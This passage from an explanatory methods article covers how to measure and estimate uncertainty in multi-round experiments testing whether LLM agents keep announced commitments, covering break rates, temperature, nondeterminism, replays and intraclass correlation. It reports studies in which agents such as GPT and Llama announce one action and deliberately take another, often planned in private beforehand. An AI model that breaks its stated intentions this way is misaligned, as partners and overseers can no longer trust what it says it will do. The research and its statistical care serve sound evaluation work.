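# Statistical Power and Variance in Multi-Round Tests of Whether AI Agents Keep Commitments

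## What a commitment-keeping game measures

A commitment-keeping game is an experiment in which AI agents announce what they intend to do and then choose an action. The agents are language models (programs that generate text), and researchers treat their output as moves. They compare each announcement with the action that follows and report how often the two differ. This matters because companies increasingly let such agents negotiate and divide work with each other, and an agent's stated intention is of little use to its partners if it does not predict what the agent does next.

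These experiments are cheap to run, and a single study can report more than a hundred thousand decisions. But the decisions come in groups. In each group, the same few agents play many rounds together and react to what happened earlier, and usually every group starts from the same prompt text. The uncertainty in the results depends much more on the number of groups, and on how much they differ, than on the number of decisions. It also depends on exactly what the study is meant to estimate, which is easy to leave vague.

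### One study in detail

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests groups of five agents on six classic problems from economics, including the Diner's Dilemma. Each problem is a game in the everyday sense of a set of rules. For statistical purposes, a game (or episode) is one complete play under those rules, which lasts ten rounds in this paper. The agents start each game with no memory of earlier games.

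In each round, every agent first writes a private plan covering the action it intends, what it will say in public, and how it will react to the others. The agents then announce their actions in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier announcements. Once all five have spoken, each agent picks its real action. The prompt for this choice repeats the agent's own plan and announcement, so an agent that breaks its word has not lost track of it. Finally, the agents see everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, and each gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short assessment. These notes go into the next round's planning prompt and, in the published prompt templates, are the only thing carried over between rounds.

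Announcements in a commitment-keeping game are what economists call cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines as costless, non-binding communication with no direct effect on payoffs and no enforcement of truthfulness. Cheap talk can still carry information when the players' interests are aligned closely enough. The prompts also instruct each agent to maximise its own outcome and never instruct it to keep its word, so an agent that breaks an announcement for profit is roughly following its instructions.

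The main outcome is the break rate, the share of agent-rounds (one agent's behaviour in one round) in which the agent's action differs from its public announcement. The table gives the break rates for groups in which all five agents run the same model.

| Rules | What each agent chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish; all split the bill equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
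| El Farol Bar | Go out or stay home; going pays only if at most two go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0–5 fish; all earn nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not; all lose 5 if nobody does | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | Pay 0–5 tokens into a pool; all share 1.5 times the total | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
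| Weakest Link | Effort of 0–5; the reward depends on the lowest effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Each cell is one condition, a fixed combination of model, rules and partners. Besides these 18 conditions, the researchers ran 108 in which one or two agents used a different model from the rest. They ran 20 games in each of the 126 conditions, for a total of 2,520 games and about 126,000 agent-rounds, at an estimated cost of $1,685 in fees to the model providers. The paper uses "trial" to mean a complete game, but when it gives GPT's break rate as a percentage of "Diners trials", it means agent-rounds.

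Each model's break rate varies with the rules of the game. Llama's is the highest of the three under five sets of rules and by far the lowest under the sixth, the Tragedy of the Commons. The widest range within one model is Llama's, from 10.1% to 98.6%. Shi and colleagues write that the same model ranges from 0% to 98.6%, but the 0% is Claude's rate in Weakest Link and the 98.6% is Llama's in El Farol. Llama's range is still wide enough to support the substance of their finding.

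The private plan lets the researchers ask whether agents intend a break from the start. They compute

premeditation rate = (breaks in which the announcement already differed from the private plan) ÷ (all breaks).

For GPT and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma, and for Llama in El Farol, more than 96% of broken commitments were already in the plan. For GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% were, and the rest look like changes of mind after hearing the other players. As the paper acknowledges, the plan is itself generated text, and it may not reflect the computation that produced the action. The paper's written definition of premeditation also excludes a final action that matches neither the plan nor the announcement, but the printed formula counts it whenever the plan and announcement differ. This discrepancy can affect games with six possible actions but not those with two, so the premeditation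 rates for fish, tokens and effort are a little less certain than those for dishes and bars.

Mixed groups produced the other headline result. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent announcing first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 to their 2.62. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This is plausible, but some results in the appendix fit it badly. Two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 4.38, which is 2.85 more than the majority got. The text also puts the payoff gaps in El Farol below 0.40, but the appendix lists gaps as large as 8.51. The mixed games are good evidence that the make-up of a group can change payoffs a great deal, but weaker evidence that one model is consistently the victim.

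### The one-shot companion study

The same six sets of rules can also be used for a single round. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The design also differs in that the researchers, not the models, chose the announcements. They worked through every distinct combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five, told one model what it had "publicly announced", and asked for its action. They sampled each answer five times and took the most common one as the decision. Assigning the announcements gave every model the same incentives to deviate, which makes comparison between models fair. It also let the researchers sort broken commitments by who benefits. On average, models deviated 72.9%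 of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense.

Assigning announcements makes the overall rate hard to interpret. If the assigned announcements are evenly spread over the options, a program that ignores its announcement and always plays the same action will deviate half the time when there are two actions and five times in six when there are six. Averaged over three sets of rules of each kind, that comes to 66.7%. GPT-5-mini also scored 66.7%, with almost exactly this pattern, deviating 50% of the time under each two-action set of rules and 83% under each six-action set. The match does not prove that the model ignored its announcements, since other strategies could give the same totals, but the models' explanations offer some support for that reading. A second model rated how far each explanation showed awareness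 of breaking a promise, and about 83% of GPT-5-mini's breaks got the lowest rating, which is for explanations that do not mention the announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that most breaks look like unreflective payoff-seeking.

The difference between the 56.6% and the rates from the repeated games is therefore not evidence of a trend. The 18 single-model conditions in *When Agents Lie* average 48.6%, but those games used other models, let agents choose their own announcements, and had partners that remembered earlier rounds.

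### Keeping a commitment is not the same as cooperating

An agent can break commitments often without behaving badly towards the group, as the Diner's Dilemma shows. The expensive dish gives its buyer 5 more units of enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, of which the buyer pays a fifth, or 1.2. Ordering it therefore always leaves the buyer 3.8 better off. But each diner earns 3.00 if all five order the cheap dish and only 2.00 if all five order the expensive one, so cooperating means ordering the cheap dish.

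Llama breaks 98.4% of its announcements here and earns 2.99 per round, almost the full cooperative payoff. It announces the expensive dish and then orders the cheap one. GPT breaks 96.7% and earns 2.00, because it announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one. Two nearly identical break rates go with opposite conduct towards the group. All four combinations of keeping and cooperating turn up in the data:

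| | Mostly keeps its announcements | Mostly breaks its announcements |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | Claude in Weakest Link: 0.0% broken, payoff 5.00 out of a possible 5.00 | Llama in the Diner's Dilemma: 98.4% broken, payoff 2.99 |
| **Defects** | Claude in the Diner's Dilemma after the first round: 18.6% broken, payoff 2.00 | GPT in the Diner's Dilemma: 96.7% broken, payoff 2.00 |

Over time, the mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents become honest without becoming cooperative. In the first round, both models announce the cheap dish but order the expensive one, breaking about nine announcements in ten. By the fourth round, both announce and order the expensive dish, so the break rate is zero. Mutual trust scores rise from about 1.3 to about 4.0 over the same period, but the payoff stays at 2.00 throughout. An evaluator with only the break rates could correctly report that the agents had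 become honest, but would be wrong to infer that they had started cooperating.

Other evaluations measure the second quantity. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of four social dilemmas including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, tests whether various mechanisms sustain cooperation. It does not score whether agents honour stated commitments, so its results and a break rate are not interchangeable.

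When agents talk freely, deciding what counts as a broken commitment takes care. In one transcript from *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of apologies between agents in repeated games, Claude proposes that both players choose the cooperative option, then defects while its partner cooperates, which is a clear break. In another, Claude describes both players choosing the defecting option as cooperation. If an agent promises to "cooperate" in that sense and then defects, whether it kept its commitment depends on whether the scorer goes by the word "cooperate" or by the move the agent meant by it. Shi and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by having each agent name an action from a fixed list, so that a program can compare it with the action the agent takes.

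### Different rates from the same games

Suppose the experimenter has settled what a break is. Several quantities could still serve as "how often agents break their word". Let B equal 1 if a given agent breaks its announcement in a given round of a given game, and 0 if it does not. With 20 games, 10 rounds and 5 agents, a condition has 1,000 such values. From them one can compute:

- the break rate per agent-round, which is the average of all 1,000 values;
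- the break rate in a chosen round, which is the average of the 100 values from that round;
- the share of games with no break, which is the fraction of the 20 games in which all 50 values are zero.

For Claude in the Diner's Dilemma, these measures differ widely. Claude broke all 100 of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each of the last eight. The overall average of 26.7% is far below the first-round rate but higher than the rate in most other rounds. Since every agent broke its first announcement, the share of games without a break is zero, even though Claude kept 73.3% of its announcements overall.

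This is not a freak case. Four conditions have an average between 25% and 30%, and they describe four different histories:

| Condition | First round | Second round | Tenth round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 21% | 26.7% |
| GPT, Public Goods | 97% | 62% | 5% | 25.5% |
| Llama, Weakest Link | 72% | 52% | 10% | 25.0% |
| GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 33% | 29.2% |

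GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma is the best of the four in the first round, which is the relevant measure for someone who will deal with an agent only once. It is the worst in the later rounds, which are the relevant measure for a long relationship. If a single broken promise would be a disaster, the relevant number is the share of games with no broken promises, which the study does not report.

That share also cannot be calculated from the break rate alone, because it depends on how the breaks cluster. Suppose an agent makes one promise in each of ten rounds and keeps each with probability 98%. If the rounds are independent, meaning a break in one does not change the chance of a break in another, the chance of a clean game is 0.98^10, or about 82%. If the rounds are perfectly dependent, so that the agent keeps every promise in 98% of games and breaks them all in the other 2%, the chance is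 98%. The break rate is 2% in both cases. With five such agents, and so 50 promises per game, the chance of a clean game falls to about 36% if all the promises are independent, but stays at 98% if they are perfectly dependent across both rounds and agents.

The same distinction arises when testing agents on ordinary tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) separates the average success rate, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k), and the chance that all *k* succeed (pass^k). Many papers report only the average success rate, too often from a single run. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that pass^k equals the single-attempt success rate raised to the power *k* only if the attempts are independent.

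In practice, repeated attempts can be far from independent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, it would succeed 20 times in a row about 0.002% of the time, but the estimated figure was 46.89%. The figure is so much higher because the model nearly always completes some tasks and almost never completes others. The choice of measure also changes the model's rank, from fifth on single attempts to second on all 20. Promises may not behave exactly like business tasks, but an evaluator who has only an average break rate should not use it to guess the share of games with no broken promises.

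### Mean, variance, standard error, interval, power

A study can only estimate the quantity a researcher picks, because another 20 games would have given a somewhat different result. A few basic terms describe how much results vary from one set of games to another.

Start with one number per game, say the share of its 50 announcements that the agents broke. The *mean* is the average of these numbers over the games. The *variance* measures how far the games scatter around that mean: take each game's distance from the mean, square it, add the squares up and divide by the number of games minus one. Its square root, the standard deviation, is back in the original units. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimated mean and the true one, and for *G* independent games it is

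standard error = standard deviation of the games ÷ √G.

Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

As an illustration, a condition might have 20 games, with an assumed mean break rate of 27% and an assumed standard deviation between games of 20 percentage points. The standard error is 20 ÷ √20, or about 4.5 points. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the standard error. At the usual 95% level and with only 20 games, it extends about 2.1 standard errors to each side of the mean, so here it runs from roughly 18% to 36%. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Treating the 1,000 agent-rounds as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too small when decisions within a game resemble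 one another.

*Power*, which is used in planning a study, is the probability that the study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With the same assumed standard deviation of 20 points and 20 games in each of two conditions, the conventional test at the 5% level detects a true 10-point difference in break rates only about one time in three, and a 20-point difference nearly nine times in ten. We therefore learn very little when a low-powered study finds "no significant difference". For small AI evaluations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting the size of a difference with its confidence interval and treating significance tests as secondary. That suits these games well, since an interval from −5 to +25 points shows how uncertain the estimate is.

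The standard deviation in this example had to be assumed. Shi and colleagues state that they report standard deviations across games, but the one printed beside each break rate in their round-by-round results is the spread across the ten rounds. For Claude in the Diner's Dilemma, it is 25.3 points, and without the first round it would be about 7. This spread measures how much behaviour changed during play and cannot be converted into a standard error for the condition.

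The formula also fails when an agent keeps all its commitments or none. Claude broke none of its 1,000 announcements in Weakest Link, so all 20 games have the same value, and both the standard deviation and the computed standard error are zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when an agent succeeds in all its attempts or in none, the estimated error vanishes, but the true probability need not be one or zero. "Perfect honesty", the paper's phrase for this condition, describes only the games that took place, and Claude might break an announcement in the next one.

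### Which population a result describes

A standard error always refers to some population from which the data could have come. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives its error formulas by treating the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen set. The larger set is less obvious in a commitment-keeping study, where there are at least three candidates.

The narrowest population is every game that the same model could play under the same rules with the same prompt. Twenty independent games are a small sample from this population, and the calculation above applies to them directly.

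A wider population includes other wordings of the same instructions. Shi and colleagues gave all models identical prompts, which helps in comparing models but means that the study tests only one wording. Playing 2,000 games per condition would shrink the standard error to a tenth of its size but would not show how the results vary with wording. Shi and colleagues note that Claude's sudden turn to honesty in the Diner's Dilemma could reflect habits sensitive to the prompt rather than learning from experience.

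*New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, makes a similar distinction for question-and-answer tests between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The second has wider confidence intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Neither measure is right in general, so the evaluator has to choose one and say which it was.

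The widest claim is about other games, or about how a model keeps commitments in general. The sample for this claim is only six games, which the researchers picked as well-known examples, not at random from a list of situations in which agents make promises. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the general difficulty. Under suitable sampling conditions, a benchmark score estimates a model's expected error on that particular problem, but researchers often want to infer progress on a much broader task. Generalizing from these games is hard because the rules matter so much. Llama's break rate averages 64% across all six games, 47% without the Diner's Dilemma and El Farol, and 10% in the Tragedy of the Commons alone. This spread supports Shi and colleagues' request that readers not cite their rates as estimates for deployed systems outside the conditions they tested.

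## Why the same game comes out differently each time

All 20 games in one of Shi and colleagues' conditions start from the same model, rules and prompt. If the same prompt always produced the same output, the games would be identical and one would be enough. They differ because software picks the model's words partly at random, and because the model's calculations vary slightly from one request to the next. Each small difference then becomes part of the prompts that follow.

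### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, call this draw the clearest source of randomness within the agent.

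A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has score *z_i*, then

probability of token *i* = exp(*z_i* ÷ *T*) ÷ (sum of exp(*z_j* ÷ *T*) over all tokens *j*).

Suppose that at temperature 1 an agent has an 80% chance of naming the action it announced and a 20% chance of naming the other. At temperature 0.7 the chances become 88% and 12%. At temperature zero the decoder always takes the top-scoring token instead of sampling, so this agent never breaks the commitment.

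Lowering the temperature changes how often a model breaks its commitments, as well as how much that rate varies, so a result at temperature zero may not describe the same model at the setting its users have. Some models don't allow the temperature to be changed. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

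### Temperature zero on a shared server

Even with no random draw, the same prompt often gives different text from one run to the next, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

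The order of addition changes because servers process many customers' requests in batches. As *LLM-42* (2026) describes, the routines that do the sums divide the work differently for different batch sizes. The resulting errors are tiny, but they pass from one layer to the next and from one token to the next. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that if the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can swap their order.

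The same batch of requests gives the same result every time, but a customer has no control over who else is using the server, so the batch can change between runs. People often blame the chips, because their many cores work in parallel and may finish in any order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main cause.

To measure the effect, the lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead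 of 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some software for running models has begun to include such routines.

The split of 992 to 8 also shows that replays at temperature zero are a poor sample of the model's behaviour. Rounding can only swap tokens that are nearly tied, so sampling at temperature 1 would have chosen the two continuations about equally often. At temperature zero, how often each one appears depends on server traffic. Twenty games played in one quiet hour may resemble each other more than 20 games spread over a week. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same rounding noise also shifts token probabilities above temperature zero, although the random draw probably matters far more there.

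### How one token changes a whole game

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop in which the model produces text from the agent's current state, software extracts an action from the text, and the environment's response becomes part of the next state. In a commitment-keeping game, the environment is mostly other agents. If the first speaker in the Diner's Dilemma announces the expensive dish instead of the cheap one, the other four read that announcement before they speak. All five see it when they order, and their trust notes can carry it into the next round.

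Two replays of the same game have many chances to diverge. In Shi and colleagues' design, five agents each produce a plan, an announcement, an action and a set of trust notes in each of ten rounds, or 200 outputs per game. If each output had a 1% chance of differing from its counterpart in another replay in a way that matters, the two replays would match to the end only 13% of the time (0.99^200).

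But feedback can also dampen differences. If two agents reason differently but both order the cheap dish, the public record of their orders is the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether interaction amplifies or dampens a small, deliberate change. It alters the prompt format in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and records how far the cooperation rate moves, first when a model plays against fixed strategies and then when two models play each other. A larger shift between two models indicates amplification, and a smaller one indicates dampening.

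### What a seed can and cannot fix

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. If the model, prompt, decoder settings and arithmetic also stay the same, the model produces exactly the same text each time, even at a high temperature. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can get close to this if they also control the batching.

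A hosted service gives them much less control. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide, repeating a seed gives "(mostly) deterministic" output, and each reply carries a fingerprint code that changes when the company alters its systems. In a separate guide, OpenAI warns of a small chance that replies differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft says requests that allow longer replies are generally less repeatable. OpenAI may also remove the seed option, since a user's forum post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company lists it as deprecated.

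Scores can vary even when records show no change in the agent setup. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reran one fixed setup nine times, with matching fingerprints for every component it could record. The scores averaged 47.97, with a standard deviation of 3.79 points. The researchers could not rule out hidden changes on the provider's side.

A seed does fix the random choices in the experimenter's own program, including who sits where, who speaks first and any chance events in the game. In a paper, "20 seeds" usually means 20 independent replays. The seeds need to be different, because on a perfectly repeatable system 20 games with the same seed would be identical.

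### Ten replays of a collective-risk game

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) counted how often replays of the same game match. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 by the end, an average of 2 units per player per round, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a known probability that everyone loses their savings. The players cannot talk, so there is no break rate, but they see every earlier contribution, so differences between replays can build up as they do in a commitment-keeping game.

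The study covers five models, 3,950 games and 187,000 decisions, with ten games per condition. Every request had its own seed, derived from the game, seat and round. The service accepted the seeds but did not guarantee that repeating a request with the same seed would produce the same text, and the researchers treat any replay as a new sample.

At the usual temperature of 0.7, ten games with six copies of one model produced 6.6 distinct records on average. Two games count as the same record only if all 60 moves match. At temperature zero, the average was still 5.5. This small drop is uncertain because a rerun of the same prompt at 0.7 gave 6.1.

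The averages also combine very different models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 units in nearly every round at both temperatures, so ten of its games contain only one or two distinct records. The published shares of players who did this imply that the other four models averaged about 7.9 distinct games out of ten at temperature 0.7 and 6.5 at temperature 0.

How much these differences matter depends on which outcome is measured. GPT-5.6 Luna's average contribution stayed between 19.7 and 20.1 units at every risk level above zero, but the number of its groups that reached the target ranged from five to nine out of ten. All 23 groups that failed were on or ahead of schedule after nine rounds and fell short in the last round. Similarly, a commitment study could find that the break rate is steady while the share of games with no break varies widely.

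The study also shows how reusing random seeds can skew outcomes. The program settled each lottery with a random number that depended only on the game's position, from 1 to 10, within its condition, so all 3,950 games shared ten draws. All ten happened to be below 0.47. In the main set of single-model games, 143 groups missed the target and 96 of them lost everything, compared with about 69 expected from the stated risks. The agents never saw the draws, and Huynh and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting expected payoffs instead of actual payoffs, which would have depended on those ten draws.

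### What 60,000 coding runs add

Ten games per condition are too few to measure run-to-run variation precisely. The largest data set on this variation is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which studied coding agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested three models, each with two sets of supporting software and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. For each combination, the best of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst.

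In all six comparisons, the standard deviation of the scores was at least as large at temperature zero as at the model's usual temperature. With ten runs each, these standard deviations are rough estimates, so the data don't establish that temperature zero increases the variation. The average did fall a great deal for one model, DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero with the same supporting software.

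The runs usually split very early. For that same setup, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs by another model at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

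From this variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level:

| True difference | Lowest variation seen (SD 0.7 points) | Median (SD 1.5 points) | Highest (SD 1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

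Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 9 runs are 4,500 attempts per agent and 36 runs are 18,000. The calculation also assumes that the standard deviation is known, but a single run isn't enough to estimate it.

The same mechanism should operate in games, where a small early difference changes what the model reads next, even at temperature zero. The run counts from coding tests don't apply, though, because a coding score averages over 500 separate tasks, which smooths out most of the randomness, while the break rate from one game comes from a single connected history. With the 20-point standard deviation between games assumed earlier, the same calculation gives nearly 1,600 games per condition to detect a 2-point difference. Games also have several agents whose random choices affect each other, while a code repository does not react strategically. On the other hand, when a game offers only a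 short menu of actions, differences that would change what a coding agent does may not change which action a player picks.

### Which variance more replays reduce

All ten runs in each combination used the same 500 tasks, so the spread of their scores says nothing about how results would change with other tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

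total variance = variance between items + average variance from sampling within an item.

An item is whatever the test varies, such as a question, a coding task or a situation in which an agent makes a promise. With *N* randomly chosen items and *K* independent replays of each,

standard error² = (variance between items ÷ *N*) + (sampling variance ÷ (*N* × *K*)).

More replays increase *K*, which appears only in the second term.

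As an illustration, assume that in half of all situations an agent breaks its promise 10% of the time, and in the other half 70% of the time. The average is 40%. The variance between items is 0.3², or 0.09, and the sampling variance is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.15. If each replay tests one promise, the standard errors are:

| Design | Total replays | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
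| 20 situations, 1 replay each | 20 | 11.0 points |
| 20 situations, 10 replays each | 200 | 7.2 points |
| 20 situations, unlimited replays | unlimited | 6.7 points |
| 80 situations, 1 replay each | 80 | 5.5 points |

Eighty replays spread over 80 situations beat any number of replays of the first 20.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't avoid this. If each decision in the example depended on a single token, the 10% situations would become 0% and the 70% situations 100%. Sampling variance would disappear, but the variance between items would rise from 0.09 to 0.25. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variation came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from sampling at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

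Replays can still be very useful. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and Wang found that random variation in the models' answers is then usually the larger source of noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing answers question by question and averaging over replays cut the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. However, all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and most such tests have far more items than a commitment study has sets of rules or wordings.

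Replaying the same prompt cast doubt on one of Grok 4.20's results in the collective-risk game. In the original games, the model contributed 6.2 units more at 90% risk than at 10%, a gap that chance alone would produce only about once in a hundred times. The gap was 6.1 units at temperature zero but only 1.9 in the rerun at the usual temperature, and chance could easily explain the smaller gap. Huynh and colleagues therefore did not treat the difference as a stable response to risk.

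Grok's average contribution over those two risk levels looked much more stable. It was 35.1 units in the original games, 35.6 in the rerun and 35.1 at temperature zero, with 20 games in each set. Then the researchers reworded the prompt without changing any rule, and the average fell to 20.6. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the 60 earlier games, or from another 600 with the original prompt.

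## Rounds and players in one game are not independent

In each condition, Shi and colleagues recorded 1,000 decisions from only 20 games. Decisions in the same game are usually more alike than decisions from different games, so 50 decisions from one game carry less information than 50 from separate games would. Treating all the decisions as independent can make a standard error several times too small.

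### How decisions in a game affect each other

In the Diner's Dilemma, all five agents read the same announcements before they order, so one persuasive message can sway several of them at once. After the round, agents can retaliate against partners who broke their word, and they use their trust notes to plan the next round. One sample note in the paper reads "Announced CHEAP but defected to EXPENSIVE", next to a trust score of 2 out of 5. An agent that reads this note while planning may break its own next announcement, and its partners may then write similar notes about it. One early break can therefore raise the break rate for the rest of that game without affecting the other 19 games.

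Economists face the same problem when groups of people play repeated games in a laboratory session. Fréchette (2012), in *Session-effects in the laboratory*, distinguishes static session effects, which come from something constant throughout the session, such as the person running it, from dynamic ones, which come from what happens during the session. Trust notes produce dynamic effects, while a company's change to its model between two evenings of testing would produce a static one.

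Fréchette's example of a dynamic effect is the median game, in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and the payoff depends on that choice and on the group's median. The players in a session never all chose the same number in the first period, and the first median differed between sessions. But in all 12 sessions the first median remained the median in every later period, and in 11 of them every player was choosing it by the tenth period. At that point a second player from the same session adds no information, and the experiment has about 12 observations however many people took part.

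The payoffs in Shi and colleagues' appendix also show some dependence. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent earns 0 if it volunteers, 1 if only others do, and −5 if nobody does. Because only three payoffs are possible, the published mean and standard deviation determine roughly how often each occurred. For Claude, nobody volunteered in about 71 of the 200 rounds, including the first round of all 20 games. In the other 180 rounds, Claude agents volunteered about 29% of the time. If they had decided independently, about 32 of those rounds would have had no volunteer, but about 51 had none. Differences between early and late rounds are too small to explain the gap.

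GPT agents showed the opposite pattern. They volunteered about 20% of the time. If they had decided independently, about 65 of the 200 rounds would have had no volunteer, but the actual number was about 51. Claude agents tended to make the same choice as their partners, while GPT agents tended to divide the roles, perhaps because they had heard who planned to volunteer. These figures measure actions, not broken announcements, but they suggest that dependence can be positive or negative even under the same rules.

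### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of total variance that lies between games:

ρ = variance between games ÷ (variance between games + variance within games).

ρ also equals the average correlation between two decisions from the same game. It is 0 when decisions in a game are no more alike than decisions from different games, and 1 when all decisions within each game are identical, even if they differ between games.

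Similar behavior within a game raises ρ only if behavior differs between games. Claude broke all 100 of its first-round announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, so the five agents in each game behaved the same way as each other and as the agents in every other game. The first round therefore adds nothing to the variance between games.

To see what ρ does to a standard error, suppose a game has *m* decisions, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *m*² gives

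variance of one game's mean = (σ² ÷ *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Averaging over *G* independent games divides this by *G*. If all *Gm* decisions were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ (*Gm*). The ratio of the two is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

effective sample size = *Gm* ÷ design effect.

In the running example, *m* is 50 and *G* is 20. At an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 decisions carry as much information as about 64 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √15.7, or about 4. The table shows the approximate 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) for a break rate of 26.7%, Claude's rate in the Diner's Dilemma.

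| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.7 points |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 671 | ±3.3 points |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 290 | ±5.1 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | ±6.7 points |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 64 | ±10.9 points |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | ±19.4 points |

Even a ρ of 0.05 makes the effective sample size about 70% smaller than the number of decisions, because each decision is correlated with 49 others. If ρ is 0.3 and two conditions have the same true break rate, a significance test that treats all decisions as independent will give a false positive about 62% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

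Longer games barely increase the effective sample size. As *m* grows, it approaches *G* ÷ ρ, which is 67 for 20 games at ρ = 0.3. Playing 100 rounds per game instead of 10 would raise it from 64 to 66 if ρ stayed the same, while playing 20 more 10-round games would double it to 127. Longer games might lower ρ, since distant rounds probably resemble each other less than neighbouring ones, but adding games is still the safer choice.

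Shortening games to a single round removes the dependence between rounds but not the dependence between players. Five agents who hear the same announcements still form a cluster, with a design effect of 2.2 at ρ = 0.3.

### How large is ρ in the running example?

The published results do not settle this, because none of the standard deviations in the appendix measures differences between games. The one beside each round-by-round break rate is the spread of ten round averages.

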